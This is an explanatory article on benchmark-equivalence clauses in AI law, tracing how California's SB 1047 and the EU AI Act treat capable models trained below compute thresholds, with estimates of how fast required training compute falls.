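# Benchmark-equivalence clauses in AI regulation

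## What is a benchmark-equivalence clause, and why add one to a compute threshold?

A benchmark-equivalence clause is a provision in an AI law that covers a model if its test performance matches that of a reference model, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. It supplements a compute threshold, which most laws on highly capable AI models use to decide who must comply. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, and a developer who uses more than that to train a model takes on duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Adding an equivalence clause also covers developers who used fewer operations to train a model that is about as good.

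These laws apply to foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers train these large models on broad data, and other people can then put them to many uses. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, the car's speed corresponds to the number of operations a chip performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 such chips a year.

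The two compute thresholds in use are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later adopted the same threshold in its frontier AI law, SB 53.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions or bugs to fix in real software. An equivalence clause sets its cutoff by benchmark scores, whereas a compute threshold sets it by operation count. The clause takes its cutoff from the scores of a reference model or class of models.

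### Why legislators count operations

Legislators worry that a model could be capable of helping someone build a weapon or break into a network. Compute is a proxy for that capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured, and compute is unusually easy to measure.

Training compute also tracks capability reasonably well. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its errors in predicting text, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. Compute is inexpensive to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can learn of a model in advance. The companies that rent out the chips can check the figure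 without seeing trade secrets. And because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

An operation count is harder to dispute than a test score, but there is no standard method of counting, and people disagree about what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, while a recital of the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In 2024 the choice hardly mattered, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. It matters more now because reinforcement learning after the initial run has become more important. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites this change when it calls pre-training compute an example of a proxy gone wrong. The figures also aren't routinely checked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, and all of them rely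 on developers' own reports.

### How a smaller training run can match a larger one

The most obvious way to make a model more capable without more training compute is to use better algorithms and data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The essay attributes much of the gain to developers moving from raw web text to filtered and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

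Distillation is quicker still. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model picks up much of the ability with less compute than it would need to learn it from scratch. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual method of counting understates the compute behind such models because it leaves out the operations used to train the teacher.

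Developers can also improve a model's performance by having it use more computation when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on two benchmarks of science and mathematics as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute. Letting a finished model work for longer requires no further training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no regime that attaches an obligation to this kind of compute. The shift can reduce the training compute used for even leading models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running index of its research, records that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into further training of a smaller model.

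### How fast the required compute falls

The most commonly quoted estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. Epoch AI now reports a statistical interval of 1.5 to 64 for that factor.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about six. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never sat the same test. Then they assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F through

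C = k ln F + b

where k is the return on extra compute and b stands for the quality of algorithms and data. They took k from families of models that share one training recipe and differ mainly in size, which gave 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. Holding C fixed, the compute required falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k. It rests on twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama, and depending on the generation the answer runs from 1 to 50.

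Both studies try to isolate progress in method, so Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from the data. For an equivalence clause, it matters little to a regulator whether a low-compute model caught up through better methods or by copying. The better guide is therefore the catch-up rate. This is how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a level of performance falls once some model has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 per year for models of 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages across levels of performance. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, which is a reason for caution. MIRI's overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

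These rates translate directly into the life of a threshold. If the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by a factor g every year, then after t years it has fallen by g^t. A tenth of the compute suffices when g^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln g

| Yearly factor g | Source of the estimate | Time until a tenth of the compute suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2024 study, pre-training only | 2.1 years |
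| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted mean | 7 months |

The European compute threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations in about two years.

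The formula assumes that g is the same every year and at every scale, which may be false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, a developer with a small budget gains less from the same ideas than the yearly factor suggests. The measured rates may also be too high because developers train newer models with the popular benchmarks in mind, and the resulting rise in scores makes catching up look faster than it is.

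Other recent estimates do not narrow the range much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes 3 to 60. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed the rate for a model of automated AI research and found that sources disagreed about it more than any other input, with estimates differing by an order of magnitude. Three does look too low for catching up. Even a sceptic who criticised MIRI's method in the comments on the post agreed, and forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year for one level of performance.

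Actual models follow a less smooth path than any of these rates. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model past 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, according to Maldonado (2026), in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. In the data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, it scores between 45 and 50 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in the same range with far less compute, by outside estimates. By the end of September, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, had scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of the American threshold and well below the European one. A week is too short for general algorithmic progress to explain the gap in compute between Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some developers get more capability from the same compute than others, so a threshold based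 only on compute puts the heaviest duties on the least efficient developers.

### Trigger, exemption or evidence

One of three ways a law can use test performance is as an alternative trigger, so that the law covers any model that either crosses the compute threshold or performs like the models that do. This is a benchmark-equivalence clause in the strict sense, and versions of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, contained one.

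Performance can also exempt a model, which narrows coverage. The EU AI Act lets a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Finally, officials can use performance as evidence when deciding whether to cover a model. The European Commission may designate models below the threshold case by case, based on their capabilities. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) contrasts this power with the laws of California and New York, which have no explicit equivalent.

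The designs differ in who has to act and what happens if nobody does. Under an alternative trigger, the developer of a model below the compute threshold must work out whether it has matched the reference, and it breaks the law if it gets this wrong. Under an exemption, the developer is covered until it makes its case. If an official decides, a capable model below the threshold isn't covered until the regulator notices it, runs or commissions the tests, and issues a decision. That is easier on developers, but it makes coverage depend on the regulator's staffing.

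### Fixed and moving references

Whatever role performance plays, the law must also specify which models to use as the reference. The reference can be fixed to models from a stated date, such as those trained in 2024, or it can move to whichever models are the most advanced at the time of assessment. The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities uses a moving reference.

With a fixed reference, a model dangerous enough to be covered this year will still be covered in five years. But the number of covered developers grows, because each year's efficiency gains bring more of them up to the old standard. A moving reference keeps the group small, which is what Maldonado wants from a definition of the frontier, but models fall out of the group without becoming safer. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another,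 while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a model that matched the leader and was not improved would drop out of a 0.2-unit band in four or five months.

If a law is meant to address a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the reference should stay fixed, because other developers' progress does not make that ability less dangerous. A moving reference suits a law meant to address the unknown properties of the newest models.

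### Do compute thresholds still work?

The case against compute thresholds is partly about incentives. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, compares them with American banking rules that depend on a bank's size. Banks generally want to grow, whereas developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to use less. Regulators then have two poor options. They can raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but then it covers only the largest firms, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. Or they can leave it unchanged, and much of the industry will cross it. Epoch AI's projections, which Maldonado cites, put roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

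Defenders reply that a threshold is a filter and was never meant to measure danger. Heim and Koessler would use it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then use capability tests to decide what the developer must do about them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, argues that without some filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which start-ups could not afford. It adds that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably show up there first. It calls the "similar capabilities" wording of SB 1047 "a bit of a fudge" but defends it, arguing that the industry moves too fast for anything neater.

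Defenders and critics of compute thresholds are mostly talking about different models. Defenders have in mind the first model to reach a dangerous capability, while critics have in mind, say, the tenth, which arrives two years later on a fraction of the budget. Transformer explicitly sets aside whether thresholds should fall as capabilities spread to smaller models. A compute threshold is decent at catching the first model but bad at catching the tenth, and GPT-5 suggests that even the first may not always come from the largest training run. An equivalence clause with a fixed reference covers the tenth directly, so a legislature doesn't have to lower the threshold every year.

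A benchmark-equivalence clause cannot do everything the critics ask. *The Closing Window* considers the point at which a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The clause would still apply to that model on paper, but no regulator would know whom to ask for the test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a model trained on particular kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in one field and still score poorly on general benchmarks. Comparing it with a general-purpose reference model would miss it, just as the operation count does.

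## What did California's SB 1047 clause say, and why was it dropped?

The California Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 with a benchmark-equivalence clause in it. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the clause on 5 June, while the bill was waiting for a hearing in the Assembly.

Before training what the bill called a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The aim was to prevent disasters such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March text, the state's Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. Developers therefore had good reason to care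 whether the definition covered their models.

### The wording, piece by piece

The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that met either of two tests. One was a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The other was the equivalence clause, whose wording the Senate kept when it passed the bill in May. Roughly, the clause covered a model if it was trained with enough computing power that people would expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Several of the clause's phrases are unclear.

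"Sufficiently large" describes the quantity of computing power. The clause gave no number, so the quantity was whatever would make the performance likely.

"Could reasonably be expected" is an objective standard, based on what an informed person would predict regardless of what the developer believed. Because the duties began before training, the developer had to make this prediction without a finished model to test.

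The bill set no margin for "similar or greater performance." If the reference model scored 80% on a test, the bill gave no way to tell whether 77% counted as similar.

When Wiener introduced the bill in February, the phrase "in 2024" was attached to the compute threshold, as the law firm Benesch described it. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote that this was a drafting leftover, which Wiener had agreed to remove. By mid-April the phrase appeared only in the equivalence clause, where it fixed the reference point at 2024. The clause needed the date because 10^26 operations will produce a better model in 2027 than in 2024. Without it, a developer could have argued that the right comparison was with the newer model, which a model trained with less compute is much less likely to match.

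The bill required benchmarks "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models" but named none. It also didn't specify whether they had to be in common use in 2024 or at the time of the assessment. If it meant the latter, the tests would change while the reference models stayed the same, so someone would have to run old models on new tests.

The clause's reference models may also not have existed. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the required compute, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's hearing. Grok 3, the first model past 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, so unless xAI did enough of that training in 2024, no model met the clause's description. Some critics feared instead that a single badly trained model above 10^26 operations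 would lower the standard for everyone. Supporters answered that the clause plainly meant the result of a state-of-the-art training run of that size, whether or not anyone had carried one out. They suggested amendments to make this explicit and to specify a date within 2024, since the best methods in January and December differ. Their reading is sensible, but it makes the reference a hypothetical model, which cannot be tested.

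### Two readings and a distilled model

The phrase about computing power allows two readings of the clause. On the compute reading, the clause only lowers the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. A model is covered if its developer used at least as much compute as would now be needed to match the 2024 reference. On the performance reading, the clause covers any model that performs like the reference, because whatever compute produced that performance was "sufficiently large".

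The two readings give the same answer for most models but different answers for a distilled model. Suppose a developer trains one in late 2026 with 5 × 10^23 operations, 1/200 of the threshold, and it performs as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations would have two years earlier. It is covered only under the performance reading.

Under the compute reading, the answer depends on how fast training has become more efficient. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, the threshold falls by a factor of g² over two years. The published estimates of g give these results.

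| Yearly factor g | Threshold after two years | Is the distilled model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | No |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | Yes |

The model is covered only at MIRI's two catch-up rates, which include gains from copying. The compute reading therefore leaves open what the reasonable observer is supposed to know. An observer who knows only that the model was trained with 5 × 10^23 operations would not expect much from it. If the observer also knows that the developer is copying a very strong model, they would expect a lot, and the compute reading would cover nearly everything that the performance reading does.

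The compute reading fits the words better. Courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and the performance reading gives the phrase about computing power none. But people at the time mostly described the clause in terms of performance. The Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it as covering models that one could reasonably expect to have similar performance, and did not mention computing power. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls the clause a "capabilities-based threshold" and describes it as including highly capable models trained with little compute. No court ruled on which reading was correct, because the bill did not become law.

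Even on the performance reading, a distilled model might have escaped most of the bill's duties, because the April text exempted "derivative models" from them. Derivatives included modified copies of another model but excluded any model that was "entirely independently trained". This definition doesn't settle the case of a new model trained from scratch on a stronger model's outputs, which is not a copy of the stronger model but was hardly trained independently of it. If the developer instead trains somebody else's openly released model on those outputs, the result is a modified copy and so a derivative. The April text set no limit on how much extra training a derivative could receive. Supporters of the bill asked for one, and the June text set it at 25% of the compute used for the original model.

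### The limited duty exemption

The April text also compared benchmark scores in its limited duty exemption. A developer could claim this exemption from most duties if it could reasonably rule out that its model had hazardous capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction. The developer had to decide this before training, when there was no model to examine, so it was allowed to argue by comparison.

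The developer had to expect the new model to have "lower performance on all benchmarks" relevant to the definition of a covered model. The new model also had to have no greater general capability than the model it was compared with, which had to be either one outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that already had an exemption. The developer then certified its reasoning under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that made an honest mistake could correct it by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation until the developer complied.

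The standard for the exemption was much stricter than the standard for coverage. A model was covered if its overall performance across benchmarks was similar to the reference, but it was exempt only if it did worse on every benchmark. Test scores vary from run to run, so a clearly weaker model could by luck score higher on one test out of twenty and lose the exemption. One supporter of the bill recommended relaxing "all benchmarks" for this reason.

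On the performance reading, the clause also fitted awkwardly with the exemption. A model covered for its performance is about as good as the 2024 reference or better, and models outside the bill are by definition weaker than that, so a covered model could hardly score below one of them on every test. Its developer would have had to find a better model that already had an exemption, or make the case for safety from scratch.

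Supporters expected the system to work through that second option. A few leading developers would test their models thoroughly and claim exemptions for the harmless ones, and developers of weaker models could then rely on those exemptions. Developers could also claim an exemption after training, based on their own tests.

The exemption began as an obligation in the March text, which required every developer of a covered model to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The April amendments renamed the determination and made it optional. The June amendments deleted the equivalence clause but kept the exemption, including its reference to the benchmarks in the definition of a covered model. That definition no longer mentioned any benchmarks, so for about two weeks the bill called for developers to compare scores on tests that it did not identify even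 in general terms.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption on 18 June, and it does not appear in the final text. The California Chamber of Commerce had called it a catch-22, because a developer could not test a model without training it and, as the Chamber read the bill, could not train it without the test. The Chamber overstated the problem, since a developer without an exemption could still train its model if it took the precautions. The committee also reasoned that, because the bill assumed models trained with more than a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them entirely.

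### The debate over the clause

Industry groups worried about what the clause would cover in later years. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a June 2024 report, says that Wiener changed the definition to answer concerns that it would come to include smaller models. A rough calculation supports these concerns. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, then after four years a developer could match the 2024 reference with 1.2 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $1.2 million even if chips got no cheaper. By then the bill would have covered many ordinary companies, because the reference was fixed.

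Supporters replied that being cheap to train doesn't make a model harmless. They argued that if models matching 2024's best performance proved safe, developers could use the exemption, and if nobody could honestly claim one, the models were dangerous and the state should cover them. I find this persuasive about risk but less so about cost. Supporters also argued that compliance would cost very little compared with training. That is true of a $100 million training run, but audits, security and lawyers would be a noticeable expense for a company that has spent $1.2 million.

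Some critics thought the clause was anticompetitive. They believed its purpose was to keep a small company whose model matched the leaders' from having lower compliance costs than they did. Supporters answered that the bill was about capable models, and that it used 10^26 operations only as the best available approximation of capability. If so, it would be odd to exempt an equally capable model for falling below that threshold.

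The lack of named tests was harder to defend. Supporters pointed out that the clause referred to general performance, so excelling on one benchmark would not be enough for a model to be covered. But judging general performance requires deciding which tests to include and how to weight them, and the bill specified neither. A developer whose model was near the threshold could have chosen common benchmarks on which it looked weak, and the Attorney General could have chosen others.

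Some supporters of the bill also wanted the clause removed. One argued for a plain threshold of 10^26 operations because it was simpler and would cause less alarm, and because developers can often raise benchmark scores without making a model more capable in general. A plain threshold would also ensure that covered models stayed expensive, since the price of compute falls more slowly than the amount of compute needed for a given performance. The same supporter acknowledged the risk that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous but fall outside the bill.

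### From "or" to "and"

In place of the clause, Wiener put a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers were to calculate it from average cloud prices at the start of training. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, describes the purpose as excluding models from small companies. The two versions of the definition can be written as

May: more than 10^26 operations **or** performance similar to the 2024 reference

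June: more than 10^26 operations **and** a training cost above $100 million

The second condition could only add models in the May version, whereas in the June version it could only remove them. *Legal Considerations* makes this point and adds that the change had no immediate effect on models above the compute threshold, since training one in 2024 would have cost more than $100 million anyway.

The difference would have grown with time. As efficiency improved, the equivalence clause would have covered models trained with less and less compute. The cost floor has the opposite effect, because as cloud prices fall, it exempts models trained with more compute. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halves, a developer can use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applies. With better methods than those of 2024, that developer's uncovered model would be considerably more capable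 than the models the bill was written for. MultiState reports that supporters of regulation thought the change weakened the bill's original intent and would shorten its useful life.

The bill went through several more changes before the final vote.

| Text (2024) | Which models were covered | Limited duty exemption |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Above 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Optional |
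| 5 June | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Optional |
| 18 June, committee proposal | The same, plus covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Abolished |
| August, final | The same, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning | None |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised that a fixed number of operations would go out of date. It thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a disaster, and it proposed letting a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave this power to the Government Operations Agency. But only the legislature could change the $100 million cost floor, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation, so lowering the compute threshold would have had little effect, though the agency could raise it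 freely. At 2024 prices, training a model with 10^25 operations cost somewhere around $10 million, so such a model would have failed the cost condition even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25.

The final bill clearly did not cover a distilled model unless that model's own training run was enormous. The fine-tuning rule applied only to developers who started from a covered model, so it did not apply to training a new model on a covered model's outputs, however closely the new model matched the covered model's performance.

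### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that he was concerned about which models it covered. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, a secondary source, reports that he objected to a definition based on size and cost, and thought the bill would miss small models in high-risk settings and burden large ones in harmless settings.

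Restoring the equivalence clause would have answered only part of this, by covering small models that did well on general benchmarks. Neither the May text nor the final one would have covered a mediocre model, which can still do harm if, say, a hospital relies on it.

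## How does the EU AI Act cover capable models below its compute threshold?

The text of the EU AI Act covers every general-purpose model that is as capable as the most advanced ones, whatever its training compute. This is a benchmark-equivalence clause whose reference changes as the most advanced models improve, and unlike California's clause, it became law. But the European Commission, which enforces these rules, considers that for now developers have to report their own models only on the basis of how many operations were used in training. The Commission therefore has to identify highly capable models that used fewer than 10^25 operations itself.

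The Act requires providers, meaning developers that put a model on the EU market, to evaluate "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", reduce the large-scale risks these models pose, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. For other general-purpose models, providers mostly have to supply documentation and adopt a copyright policy. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

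### The definition and the two routes

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. The article's test is whether its capabilities "match or exceed" those "recorded" in the most advanced models. The Act sets no margin for "match", so the word is as vague as "similar" was in SB 1047. The plural "models" means that a developer's model need not equal the single best one, but the Act doesn't specify how many models belong to the leading group. "Recorded" suggests documented results, but the Act doesn't specify whose records count. Unreleased models probably can't serve as the reference, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research or prototyping before release.

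The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official page with the Act's current text, sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical methods "including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides, taking into account criteria in Annex XIII, that it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a).

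Point (a) applies without any decision. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must comply as soon as its model qualifies. Under point (b), the duties begin when the Commission tells the provider that it has designated the model.

Under Article 51(2), a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, the criterion in point (a) of Article 51(1). A model below the threshold is not presumed to lack them, so one trained with 4 × 10^24 operations can still meet the criterion.

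### Who has to notify the Commission

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition in point (a), or once it becomes known that it will. Read literally, this requirement applies to a developer whose low-compute model has just matched the most capable models.

The European Commission reads the duty to notify narrowly. In a footnote to its guidelines, it recognises only two triggers until it adopts further rules. These are training a model with more than 10^25 operations and making a large enough modification, also measured in compute, to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. This reading is practical because, without named tests, no developer could tell when its model matched the most advanced ones. But it also means that a model can be in the Act's systemic-risk class, with all the duties that follow, while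 its developer has no duty to notify the Commission.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, so under the guidelines its developer would have had no duty to notify the Commission. Whether the model had high-impact capabilities depends on how close it had to come to the most advanced models, which neither the Act nor the guidelines specify. If it did have them, the duties for models with systemic risk applied from the start, even if nobody at the company or the Commission had reached that conclusion. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could follow the Act's literal text and hold that such a developer should also have notified the Commission.

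The Commission could close this gap under Article 51(3), which lets it amend the thresholds and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. If a delegated act named a set of tests and a passing score, reaching that score could become a third trigger for notification. Point (a) would then work much as the clause in SB 1047 was meant to.

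Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the Act's thresholds, but only "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The article doesn't make clear whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the advancing state of the art and more efficient chips, which make larger training runs affordable, are reasons to raise it. With a benchmark trigger, the Commission could raise the compute threshold and still cover efficient developers who match the leaders.

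### Distilled models

If a developer distils its own model, the Act may cover the smaller version without any comparison of benchmark scores. The European Commission treats anything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends. So if a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and distils a small version from it, the small version plausibly inherits the larger model's classification. The argument is weaker if the company gives the small version a large pre-training run of its own.

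If a rival trains a separate model on the first company's outputs, that model has its own operation count. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the count would include the operations used to produce the outputs, but it is unclear whether it would also include those used to train the first company's model. The rival's model could therefore stay well below 10^25 operations, and only its performance or impact could then bring it into the Act's systemic-risk class.

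### What the Commission considers in a designation

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for a designation under point (b).

| Point | Criterion |
|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data |
| (c) | Training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each |
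| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including range of tasks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end users |

Benchmarks appear in only one of the annex's seven criteria, which also covers autonomy and tools. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so the European Commission could designate a model mainly for its number of users, or decline to designate a high-scoring model that hardly anyone uses. The first three criteria measure the size of a model and its training, so they seldom support designating a low-compute model, and the Commission would have to rely on the other four. The Commission notes in its published FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software.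 The Commission may also amend the annex by delegated act.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Commission's AI Office. Article 90 allows the panel to send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52(4), which contains the power to designate, refers only to alerts about concrete risk. If the panel found a low-compute model that matched leading models on benchmarks but could not point to a specific danger, the Commission would have to act on its own initiative. Because it is free to do so, the mismatch matters little in practice.

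The last two criteria have nothing to do with matching a reference model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises a report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. The report, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, argues that a model far from the frontier can still do harm if millions of people use it daily, for example by gradually spreading bias or misinformation. It proposes that developers submit monthly user numbers to the AI Office. Developers with a few thousand users would be exempt from reporting, while use by millions could lead to extra oversight. The report acknowledges that this would cover more developers and require regulators to learn how to monitor effects on society.

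### Is high capability enough?

The Act leaves room for dispute over whether a highly capable model automatically counts as a systemic-risk model, or whether someone must also show that it poses a systemic risk. Article 51(1)(a) supports the first reading because it requires only high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 likewise treats models with such capabilities as presenting systemic risks.

Article 3(65) supports the view that high-impact capabilities alone do not establish systemic risk. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to those capabilities and also has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to matters such as public health and safety. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. These further conditions would be redundant if capability were enough. Article 52(2) also lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally"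 presents no systemic risk despite meeting the capability condition in point (a), so the Act allows for a model that has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk.

The European Commission treats high-impact capabilities as enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class, and a provider that thinks its model is harmless anyway has to demonstrate it. This is the better reading, since the word "exceptionally" would make little sense if the Commission had to prove risk first. The Commission doesn't accept a provider's safeguards as grounds for this exception. Otherwise a provider could escape the duty to assess and reduce risks by promising to reduce them. A provider whose model equals the leading models in every area therefore has few arguments left, and the Commission's guidelines give no example of one that would succeed.

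It is unclear whether the Commission can designate a widely used model that is nowhere near the frontier as posing systemic risk. The guidelines reason that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present systemic risks, because Article 3(65) ties the two together. Applied strictly, this would rule out designation for reach alone. But Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", Annex XIII lists reach, and Recital 111 presents reach as an alternative to capability. The words "or an impact" would be redundant if the Commission always had to find frontier capabilities too. This uncertainty illustrates Carey's (2025) argument in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. Developers of popular but less capable models cannot rule out designation, although the Court might not uphold it.

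### Benchmark evidence in a rebuttal

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption for a model above the compute threshold must do so with its notification. The European Commission expects the provider to include any information it has about the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results. Because a provider may have to notify before it finishes training, this information can include forecasts, such as those based on how smaller models' scores rose with compute. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe other things that affect capability, including the model's architecture, data, training techniques, the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once.

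The Commission considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations as well as its scores. A provider has a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption if its model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and scores far below the leaders. If it used 3 × 10^26, it would have to explain why the model scores so poorly despite that much compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a small gap in scores is unlikely to be enough.

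The Act treats similar models on either side of the threshold very differently. Suppose two models both score five points below the leader on a set of common benchmarks. One developer used 9 × 10^24 operations, so it has no duty to notify the Commission, which would have to justify covering the model. The other used 1.1 × 10^25, so it must notify. To be exempted, it would have to argue that five points is a manifest difference, and it must carry out all the duties while it waits for a decision, because submitting arguments doesn't suspend them.

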